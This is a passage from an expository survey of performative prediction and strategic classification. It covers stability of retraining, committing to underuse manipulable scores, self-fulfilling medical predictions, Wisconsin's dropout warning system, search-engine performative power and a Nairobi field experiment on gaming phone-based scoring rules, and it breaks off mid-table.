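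Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the decision-maker pick a model at random from a list produced by an online learning algorithm, which updates its model after each round of data. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard algorithms have sublinear regret, meaning their average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

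Farina and Perdomo prove that a random choice among the models from all T rounds is stable to within the total regret divided by T, meaning that no single model would have an average loss lower by more than that amount on the data this random choice produces. The proof is short because low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the cases the algorithm saw, and the chance differences between those cases and the wider population average out. The result requires no assumption about how people respond, so it holds even if their behaviour changes in sudden jumps.

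One such algorithm is to retrain on the combined data from all earlier rounds instead of only the latest. In the example with the jump at ½, a decision-maker who starts at 0 would use 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching ½, which is also the optimal model. Provided the college corrects for changes in the average score, pooling the years also stops the alternation in the scholarship example with k = 10, and the weight again settles at 0.393.

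This measure compares all models on the data that people actually produced, whereas the Stackelberg regret that Dong and colleagues used does not. Keeping this measure low therefore leads to stability, but not necessarily to the lowest performative risk.

The result also extends to cases that the basic framework handles poorly, such as populations that remember earlier models, like the parents who still own their books after the school has stopped counting them, or that respond to several decision-makers at once. With several decision-makers, earlier guarantees required the sum of the squared factors to be below 1, so they would not cover four decision-makers with a factor of 0.5 each. Farina and Perdomo's result does not have this requirement.

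Like any lottery, a random mixture has the drawback that two identical people may face different models. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the particular model drawn, so they must know or experience it before they respond. Every model on the list must also be used on real people first. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by Farina and Perdomo, studies how few deployments are enough.

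### Committing to underuse the score

With k = 1, the college's error is lowest, at 0.289, when the weight is 0.590. Retraining settles at a weight of 0.682, where the error is 0.318. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best weight to commit to is always lower than any positive weight at which retraining could settle.

To explain why, they divide the error into two parts. One is the information loss, which would remain even if the college made the best possible use of the scores it received. The other is the loss from failing to make the best use of them:

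| Weight | Information loss | Loss from underusing the scores | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.313 |

At the stable weight, the college is already making the best use of its scores, so a slightly lower weight uses them almost as well. Even this small change reduces manipulation and makes the scores more informative. Below 0.590, further reductions lose more from underusing the scores than they gain from the added information.

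The college has a short-term incentive to break its commitment. Once students have responded to a weight of 0.590, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.742. If the college secretly used that weight to make the awards, its error that year would fall from 0.289 to 0.258. But if the next year's students expected a weight of 0.742, they would manipulate more, and the error would rise to 0.370. Continued refitting would then bring the weight back to 0.682. Breaking the commitment therefore lowers the error by about 0.03 for one year, but eventually leaves it about 0.03 higher every year than if the college had kept its commitment.

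Competition can make it impossible to keep a commitment to underuse data. Frankel and Kartik argue that a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that use it fully. The same is true of colleges competing for students with high test scores. A single college has little influence on how much students prepare, so it takes on the disadvantage of underusing scores while most of the benefit goes to others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that more competition among colleges could make admissions less accurate, and that government intervention might help. A large search engine is in a better position, because websites adapt specifically to its ranking rule.

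The college can build the commitment into routine retraining by penalising large weights. Suppose it adds λw² to its error, measured as a share of the variance of quality, each time it refits the rule. The next weight is then 1/(1 + kw² + λ). With k = 1 and λ = 0.348, retraining settles at the best weight, 0.590. With k = 10 and λ = 1.046, it stops alternating and settles at the best weight for that k, 0.323. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in small samples, but here the penalty would help even with unlimited data. Choosing the right λ still requires an estimate of k. Perdomo and colleagues also recommend a penalty to make retraining converge, though Anagnostides and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can remove the stable models worth finding.

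### How much there is to gain

If quality and ability are uncorrelated, the best weight to commit to is never less than about 79% of the stable weight, and committing to it improves accuracy only modestly. With k = 10, for example, the error is 0.567 with commitment and 0.607 at the stable weight. The college gains much more by ending the alternation between 0.887 and 0.113.

The gain from committing can be far larger when people of low quality are the most willing or able to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest this may be true of online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In the most extreme cases of their model, the stable rule is hardly better than treating everyone the same, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

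These results depend on people differing in how much they manipulate. If every student were equally able to manipulate, all scores would rise by the same amount and the college could correct for this by changing the constant. Even then, a maximum score could hide information, because students of different quality would all reach it. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model of this kind that it again helps if the college responds less to the score.

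The best weight can also be higher than the stable one, because skill at preparing for a test may itself predict success at college, in which case the college wants to reward some of it. With the costs in the scholarship example, this happens if manipulation ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for and quality makes up the rest. A college that wanted students to study harder for the test might also choose a higher weight. One that counted the cost of preparation to students would choose a lower weight than the one that maximizes accuracy. These comparisons cover only rules that multiply the score by a weight and add a constant, and a more complicated rule might do better.

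### Several features

Most scores combine several features, some of which may be easier to manipulate than others. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2020) extends the analysis to this case. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball finds that under certain conditions the best committed rule responds less to every feature than the stable rule does. Frankel and Kartik's own results suggest that the reduction should be greatest for the features that are easiest to manipulate. For example, if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to change than the share of available credit in use, a credit score should put relatively more weight on the first and less on the second.

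Ball mainly studies an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that combines the features into one score for a decision-maker. The intermediary wants the decisions to be accurate and can commit to a formula, but it can't control how the decision-maker uses the score. Giving the decision-maker only the score partly protects the commitment. A lender may react to the score more strongly than the bureau would like, but it can't restore weight that the bureau has taken off a particular feature.

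### When the stable model is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the distance between any stable model and any optimal model is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. A weak reaction therefore keeps the two close together, unless L is large.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how little this bound can guarantee. In a version of their example, the model is a number θ between −10 and 10, every case z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The convergence theorem applies because the factor, 0.75, is below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the model by 0.75, so it approaches the stable model at zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², so the stable model has the highest risk of any model available. A decision-maker who starts at 8 has a risk of −16. Retraining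 changes the model to 6, with a risk of −9, and then to 4.5, with a risk of about −5.

The optimal models are at −10 and 10, with a risk of −25. If the range were ten times as wide, the gap would be a hundred times as large, so no fixed limit on the gap applies to every problem. The bound is no help in this example because it allows a distance of 15, and no model is more than 10 from zero.

The loss in this example is artificial, but retraining can also do badly with ordinary squared error. In another of their examples, the data have a fixed average, but their spread grows in proportion to the model's prediction. Suppose the average is 10 and the standard deviation equals the prediction. Retraining always leads to a prediction of 10, because that is the average of the data, and the mean squared error is then 100. Predicting 5 would halve the error to 50, because the reduction in spread outweighs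 the error from missing the average. As with the scholarship, retraining treats the noise in the data as fixed, although the model caused some of it.

### Searching for the optimal model

To find the optimal model, a decision-maker has to learn how the data would change under models not yet in use. The search is easier if the performative risk is bowl-shaped, because improving the model step by step then leads to the optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove that the risk has this shape if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and if mixing two models' parameters never produces data with a higher average loss than mixing the data from the two models. For some kinds of response, the risk is bowl-shaped however strongly people react. The scholarship example is one of these when quality and ability are uncorrelated, so the college could find the best weight by trying small changes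 and keeping those that reduce the error, even with k = 10, where full retraining alternates.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists three families of methods, including derivative-free methods and bandit methods. Derivative-free methods deploy slightly altered versions of the current model and move in the direction that lowers the measured risk, as the college would in this example. Bandit methods treat each model as an option whose value is unknown until someone tries it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction is easier than the usual bandit problem, because each trial reveals the full data that a model produces, not just its loss.

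Plug-in methods first estimate the distribution map, then calculate the best model without further trials. In the scholarship example, one year of data could be enough. If the college publishes a weight of 0.5 and finds that 0.8 best fits the resulting scores, the retraining formula implies that k is 1, and the college can go straight to 0.590. This works only if students respond in proportion to the weight, so with real data the college would want to test several weights to check that assumption.

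Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic analyse a two-stage plug-in method for cases where the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters. The first stage deploys randomly chosen models to measure the shift, and the second calculates the best model. If the number of features is similar to the number of parameters d, getting within Δ of the lowest possible risk requires a sample size proportional to d/Δ. For general derivative-free methods, the sample size grows roughly as d²/Δ². With 10 parameters and a Δ of 0.01, ignoring constants, the plug-in method requires 1,000 samples and the general methods require 1,000,000.

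They compared the methods on the same credit simulator that Perdomo and colleagues used. When borrowers reacted weakly, the two-stage method and the derivative-free method produced clearly more accurate models than two methods that only seek stability. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When borrowers reacted very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, but the researchers could not get the derivative-free method to work even after extensive tuning. The two-stage method had an advantage, however, because the simulated borrowers shift their features in exactly the way it assumes.

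## Predictions that change the outcome itself

In the scholarship example and the credit test, people changed the features that a rule scored, but the target stayed the same. A prediction can also change the target. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. A mortality model predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction. A readmission model predicts which discharged patients will soon return. If the hospital responds to a high predicted risk with follow-up care, the patient may stay well, which makes the prediction wrong.

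A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's reactions to it make the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In reply to Morgenstern, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon first distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can. They argued that even a public prediction can come true.

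Suppose a candidate would win 65% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each percentage point a published forecast is above 50%, some overconfident supporters stay home, which lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point. A pollster who publishes 65% will be wrong, because the candidate will then win only 61.25%. But a forecast of 62% lowers the share by 3 points, to 62%, so it comes true.

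A simple drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit to Simon, shows why such a forecast exists. In a square, the horizontal position is the published forecast, from 0% to 100%, and the height is the outcome that follows it. The outcome equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner. The actual outcomes form an unbroken curve inside the square, from the left edge to the right edge. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square, and it can't end above it, because the diagonal ends at the top. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point, called a fixed point, comes true.

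The argument requires only that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The earlier example breaks this condition because every case changed from 1 to 0 at a prediction of ½, so no single forecast comes true.

A forecaster can't learn from the drawing where the curve meets the diagonal, and the curve may meet it more than once. If depositors read that nobody will withdraw their savings from a bank, they may all leave their money there. If they read that everybody will withdraw, they may all rush to do so. Either forecast would then be accurate, but the second would ruin the bank.

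### The biased coin

In the election example, a forecast that comes true has no error left to remove. But the best available prediction about an individual is usually a probability, so a decision-maker can reduce the prediction's error by making the outcome less uncertain, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows.

Each coin in their example has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θx, where the decision-maker chooses the slope θ. The true chance of heads is

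½ + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the base effect of the feature, and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction to the coin. Suppose μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. For a coin with x = +1, three possible slopes give these results:

| Slope | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (ignores feedback) | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| 0.222 (stable) | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
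| 0.250 (optimal) | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The prediction equals the true chance at the stable slope, θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The optimal model predicts 75% when the true chance of heads is 72.5%. This exaggeration adds 0.0006 to the squared error, but it also pushes the chance of heads a little further from 50%, which makes the toss less uncertain and removes 0.0012. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" to mean reducing error by changing the outcome, and "learning" to mean reducing it by fitting the data as they are. The exaggeration grows with stronger feedback. If ε is 0.25, the optimal model predicts 90% when the true chance is 80%.

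The same formulas work for a self-defeating prediction, where ε is negative. Suppose heads means dropping out of school, x = +1 marks students at high risk, and a higher predicted risk brings more help. If ε is −0.1, the stable model predicts a dropout risk of 68.2% for these students, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, and the true risk is then 68.3%. The optimal model is more accurate overall because it understates the risk, so the students get less help and the outcome stays more predictable. A school that wanted to keep these students would prefer to overstate the risk, because that would bring them more help.

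### When accuracy comes from harm

The differences in the coin example are small, but in medicine the same conflict could lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the people it would have helped.

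As an invented example, suppose the two groups are the same size, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for patients with slow-growing ones. Doctors often judge a model by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

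| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model's score improves even though one patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived. Retraining wouldn't reveal the mistake. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would give doctors even more reason to withhold treatment. It would be stable, because the data collected while doctors used it would keep matching its predictions.

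Although the example is hypothetical, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. The harm can occur even when treatment works equally well for both groups. In simulations with a range of ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

A helpful model can look like a failure for the same reason. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 30% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group have heart attacks. Doctors then use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them the drug, which lowers their rate to 10%. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.50, and a hospital that looked only at this number would withdraw the model.

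Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting in which doctors used to treat either everyone or nobody, and now treat just one of two groups. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after this change, using it has made no difference to either group's outcomes. The same predictions can be right under both policies only if each group does as well as before, so changing one group's treatment must have had no effect.

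They recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also criticise American and European regulators for focusing on predictive performance when asking companies to monitor medical models after release.

### Choosing an outcome

A decision-maker who cares about outcomes needs to know what would happen to the same person under different predictions. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study the case where a prediction can change a person's outcome but not their features. They write p*(x, ŷ) for the probability of the outcome when a person with features x receives the prediction ŷ. Because the model assumes features stay fixed, it excludes strategic classification, such as a student skipping class to get extra help.

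Suppose a school labels each student either "likely to graduate" or "at risk", and students labeled "at risk" get tutoring. One student has a 70% chance of graduating with the first label and an 80% chance with the second. If the school wants its labels to be correct, it should choose "likely to graduate", which would be right 70% of the time, while "at risk" would be right only 20% of the time. But if the school wants the student to graduate, it should choose "at risk", provided that the 10-point gain is worth the price of the tutoring.

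The two goals lead to opposite decisions, but both rely on the same two probabilities, so a decision-maker who has estimated p* can change goals without collecting new data. Kim and Perdomo call a model a "performative omnipredictor" if it contains enough information to find the best rule in a given family for every goal in a given class. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that a simple omnipredictor exists even when p* is complicated, as long as the goals and rules are simple enough.

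The data is hard to get. If a school gives every student with a certain record the same label, the school can't tell what effect the other label would have had. Assigning some labels at random solves this, but then some students who need tutoring don't get it. The school must also record its predictions, which many organisations don't do. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect whether predictions are affecting outcomes at all.

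Even with good estimates, a decision-maker has to decide how far to use them. Fybish and Susnjak describe two views that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi has criticised. On the appraisal view, the influence of predictions is potentially useful, while on the mitigation view, modellers try to model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi argues that the appraisal view may let a modeller's values undermine the credibility of the predictions, and that the mitigation view may give up real benefits. Estimating p* separately reduces the first problem, because the school can report both probabilities honestly and then argue openly about which label to use.

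### The Wisconsin warning system

From 2012 to 2023, schools in Wisconsin used the state's Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to predict whether each middle-school student would graduate from high school on time. It labelled each student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed the system's predictions for about 215,000 students. They argue that a high-risk label should be self-defeating, because it is meant to bring help that keeps the student in school.

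The system was good at identifying who was at risk. About 97% of the students it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and 70% of those labeled high-risk. These figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone. If the labels had led to very effective help, the gap between the groups would have been smaller and the system would have looked less accurate.

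To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. The system gave a student the high-risk label if an adjusted version of their score fell below 0.785. Students just above and just below this line were nearly identical apart from the label, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be an effect of the label. The results were:

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the line |
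|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

An effect of 5 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The method also can't measure the effect on students far from the line, who might benefit more or less.

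One possible reason for a weak effect is that schools had little guidance on using the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. About a third of districts didn't regularly log in to see the scores. The estimate also combines any benefit from extra help with any harm from the label, such as the discouragement that former students described in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

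Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and median income. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of those selected by the full model graduated, compared with 68% of those selected by the simpler one. Both groups had enough room to improve that raising each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates. The simpler model would miss some struggling students in good schools, but it would need much less personal data. The researchers conclude that Wisconsin's main problem was finding help that works, since it already had several ways to identify the students who needed it.

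### How far a search engine can move clicks

A graduation rate is hard to change, while a click is easy. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a search engine can influence which results people choose. They use a quantity called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In symbols, it is

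P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where z(u) is what happens to person u now, z_f(u) is what would happen if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference between them. Testing any single action gives a lower limit on P, because the firm might have a more powerful action available.

The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before they appeared on the screen. It ran for five months on the computers of 85 volunteers and recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google. When the extension moved the top result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, a lower position combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

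Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so every order the researchers tested was close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would tend to confirm its existing ranking, even if a different ranking would have been better. Google's own order did seem to reflect relevance, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in that position than other results did when the extension moved them there. But the researchers could detect this only by changing the order.

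The study's design follows a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. They assume that Google supplies 80% of the site's visitors, that 70% of these arrive when the site ranks first or second, and that the average effect at those ranks is 80% of the measured one. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiment, and the researchers had personally contacted the volunteers, so the 30% is an illustration.

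Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain from steering. A firm without this power can lower its error only by learning, while a firm with a lot of it may do better by changing what people do. Competition can reduce performative power. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, it falls to zero with just two firms offering interchangeable services, because people can leave instead of adapting.

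### Helping people makes prediction harder

Decision-makers who use predictions to change outcomes also change the data they learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much worse a model can do in the whole population than in its training sample. These limits weaken as a larger share of the sample reacts to the predictions.

The worst case is a prediction that is self-fulfilling in testing but self-defeating after release. Suppose a company tests a navigation app in San Francisco, where drivers respond in ways that make its forecasts come true, and then releases it across the Bay Area, where drivers respond in ways that make them wrong. The good test results would be misleading.

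The researchers illustrate their formula with records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Employment agencies can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes those predictions less accurate. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 people, or 3% of the sample. If these changes were reactions to a model's predictions, then under the formula there is a 95% probability that the model's error in the population exceeds its error in the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this limit and the reactions for the other 0.29. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a total error of 0.69 on the same scale.

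This guarantee is loose, so the actual error may be much smaller. The records also don't include predictions, so they can't show why people's features changed. In a second exercise, the researchers simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers and assumed that everyone who received it found work. The guarantee weakened as more people received training.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the model fitted to data from before anyone reacted to it. They recommend using the later data to estimate how many people will react when the agency introduces the model elsewhere. In their analysis, this approach gives the strongest guarantee for new people. An agency that wants to help as many people as possible may still accept a weaker guarantee.

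## How people respond in experiments

Most of the evidence so far combines real records with simulated responses. In the spam test, the credit test and the study of Prosper loans, a formula determined how people would respond to a rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested rules on real people who could earn money by gaming them. They know of no earlier work that built a rule to withstand manipulation and then measured how it performed when real people tried to game it. Researchers have documented gaming in settings from New York school exams to pollution monitoring in China, but those studies don't test the defences proposed in strategic classification research.

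### A phone app in Nairobi

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app decides how much to lend based on how the applicant uses their phone. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app guessed about them. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone, such as the number of calls and texts and the battery level. Each week it offered a new challenge and paid the earnings by mobile money.

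In the first stage, the researchers measured manipulation costs. In some weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it classified them as, for instance, high earners or intelligent. The payment rose gradually with a weighted sum of behaviours, with no cutoff. Using a phone differently for a week doesn't make someone richer or more intelligent, so any response to these challenges was pure gaming.

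### What each behaviour costs to change

The model of the participants resembles the scholarship example, but with a separate cost for each behaviour. Changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs cd²/(2γ), where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change and γ is the person's manipulation ability. If the app pays β cents per action, the best response is to change the behaviour by

d = γβ/c.

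For someone with a γ of 1, the estimated costs imply these responses:

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People can easily send more texts, but they need someone else's cooperation to receive a call. Complex behaviours, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple totals. Some of the most predictive features were also easy to change, including the phone's average battery level.

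The estimates for single behaviours are imprecise. In a direct comparison, each cent of reward per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16. But the experiment supports the general form of the model, since responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula predicts, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. People also differed widely, with someone at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

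A decision-maker who can't run such an experiment might ask people to guess the costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how Kenyan phone users would respond to various rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The online appendix to the researchers' paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, reports that the guesses implied that making more calls was about 1.4 times as hard as sending more texts, while the experiment implied about 14 times. In a simulation, a rule for predicting income built on these guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement that measured costs would have brought, but a rule for predicting intelligence achieved none.

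### Two rules for guessing income

The researchers compared two ways of choosing the weights. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum to past data and drops features that add little. The robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to any set of weights, then chose the weights with the lowest expected error after those responses. In the terms of performative prediction, it aimed for the performatively optimal model. Each rule could use at most three behaviours, so that participants could read it on a small screen. For income, the two rules paid the following amounts in cents, on top of a constant of about $3:

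| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but much less on sent texts, which are easy to change. Based on estimates of how hard each behavior is to change, a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule's penalty on sent texts and 3 fewer under the robust rule's smaller penalty.

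The researchers randomly chose which quality the app would predict, which rule it would use, and whether the participant could see that rule. Participants who could see it also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. The others knew only which quality the app was predicting and how much they could earn.

People who couldn't see the rule often changed their behavior in the wrong direction. When the app rewarded them for seeming to have a high income, they made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12 more texts on average, which would have lowered their payments. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own. Across all the challenges, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule, compared with 39% when they couldn't.

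### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the truth. (Technically, this is the square root of the average squared gap.) The results for all the qualities together were:

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Hidden rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
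| Disclosed rule, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Disclosed rule, actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rules, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule did better by 19 cents, but with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

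The October 2025 version of the paper reports that disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). It also reports that the disclosed robust rule had 9.3% more error than the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). This second figure describes an organisation that publishes its rule and improves it at the same time. Compared with the hidden robust rule, the increase is 11%.

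Earlier drafts give different figures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) puts the cost of disclosure at 23% for standard rules and about 8% for robust ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, a 2023 draft by the same authors, puts it at 17% and 6%. In all three versions, the robust rule's cost is between 35% and 40% of the standard rule's, so its relative advantage is more consistent than either cost.

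The experiment seems to contradict Ghalme and colleagues' finding that secrecy increases errors, but the two studies tested different conditions. Ghalme and colleagues' simulated borrowers learned from past decisions and had to reach a cutoff, so a slightly wrong guess could lead to rejection. The Kenyan participants had no past decisions to study, and the researchers never showed anyone a rule for a quality and then gave them a challenge with a hidden rule for the same quality. The experiment therefore measures the value of secrecy only while the rule has not leaked, and a lender would have to keep its rule secret for much longer than a week.

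### How far to trust the result

The phone data were weak predictors, explaining only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence. Even if nobody had changed their behavior, using the data would have reduced the typical error by less than 2% compared with paying everyone the same amount. For income, disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 3.5%. That increase would make using the rule worse than ignoring the phone data, though the samples are too small to be sure.

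Björkegren and colleagues also preferred qualities for which the two rules differed substantially. They acknowledge in the appendix that this tends to select rules that are unusually sensitive to manipulation. The robust method might therefore have a smaller advantage for a typical target.

Other problems seem less serious. The researchers discarded one week of data after a server failure, and they later found that they had not used the best cost estimates. Under their final model, the typical robust rule they used was still expected to achieve 90% of the possible improvement. Some participants had also practised, because the first stage had paid them to change behaviours that the later rules used. Among those who hadn't, the robust rule still had a lower error, $4.11 against $4.68.

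The model greatly overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that lead to a lot of manipulation, so it may not need precise cost estimates. This is more encouraging than Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst case, in which any error about costs can make a rule useless.

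The researchers' model depended on differences between people, as Frankel and Kartik's theory suggests. Without the unexplained differences in manipulation ability, it predicted the performance of disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody responds. When the researchers used the estimated costs to simulate retraining, the retrained rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than it would have without retraining.

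The experiment tested two defences: anticipating manipulation and keeping the rule secret. It didn't include audits, lotteries or rewards for real improvement. Because payments rose gradually, it also can't show how people respond to cutoffs, which most research on strategic classification assumes.

### Misjudging a rule that is in plain view

Even people who can see a rule may misunderstand it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) told participants how much weight an AI system gave to each feature, then asked them to respond to the system. They had a limited budget for changing the features, and the cost of changes varied in three steps, so the best response was to spread the budget over several features.

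People tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when the rule had more features or very unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some participants put too much into whichever feature started lower, as if to even out their results.

To see the effect of such a bias, suppose a school gives an exam a weight of 0.7 and an interview a weight of 0.3, and accepts applicants with a weighted total of at least 60. Applicants think the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They can all make enough effort to reach what they believe is the cutoff, and the effort needed to change each mark grows with the square of the change.

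| Exam and interview marks | True total | Total as the applicant sees it | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 76 | 57.8 | 60.4 | Does nothing | Rejected |
| 50 and 70 | 56.0 | 58.0 | Climbs to a true total of 58.1 | Rejected |
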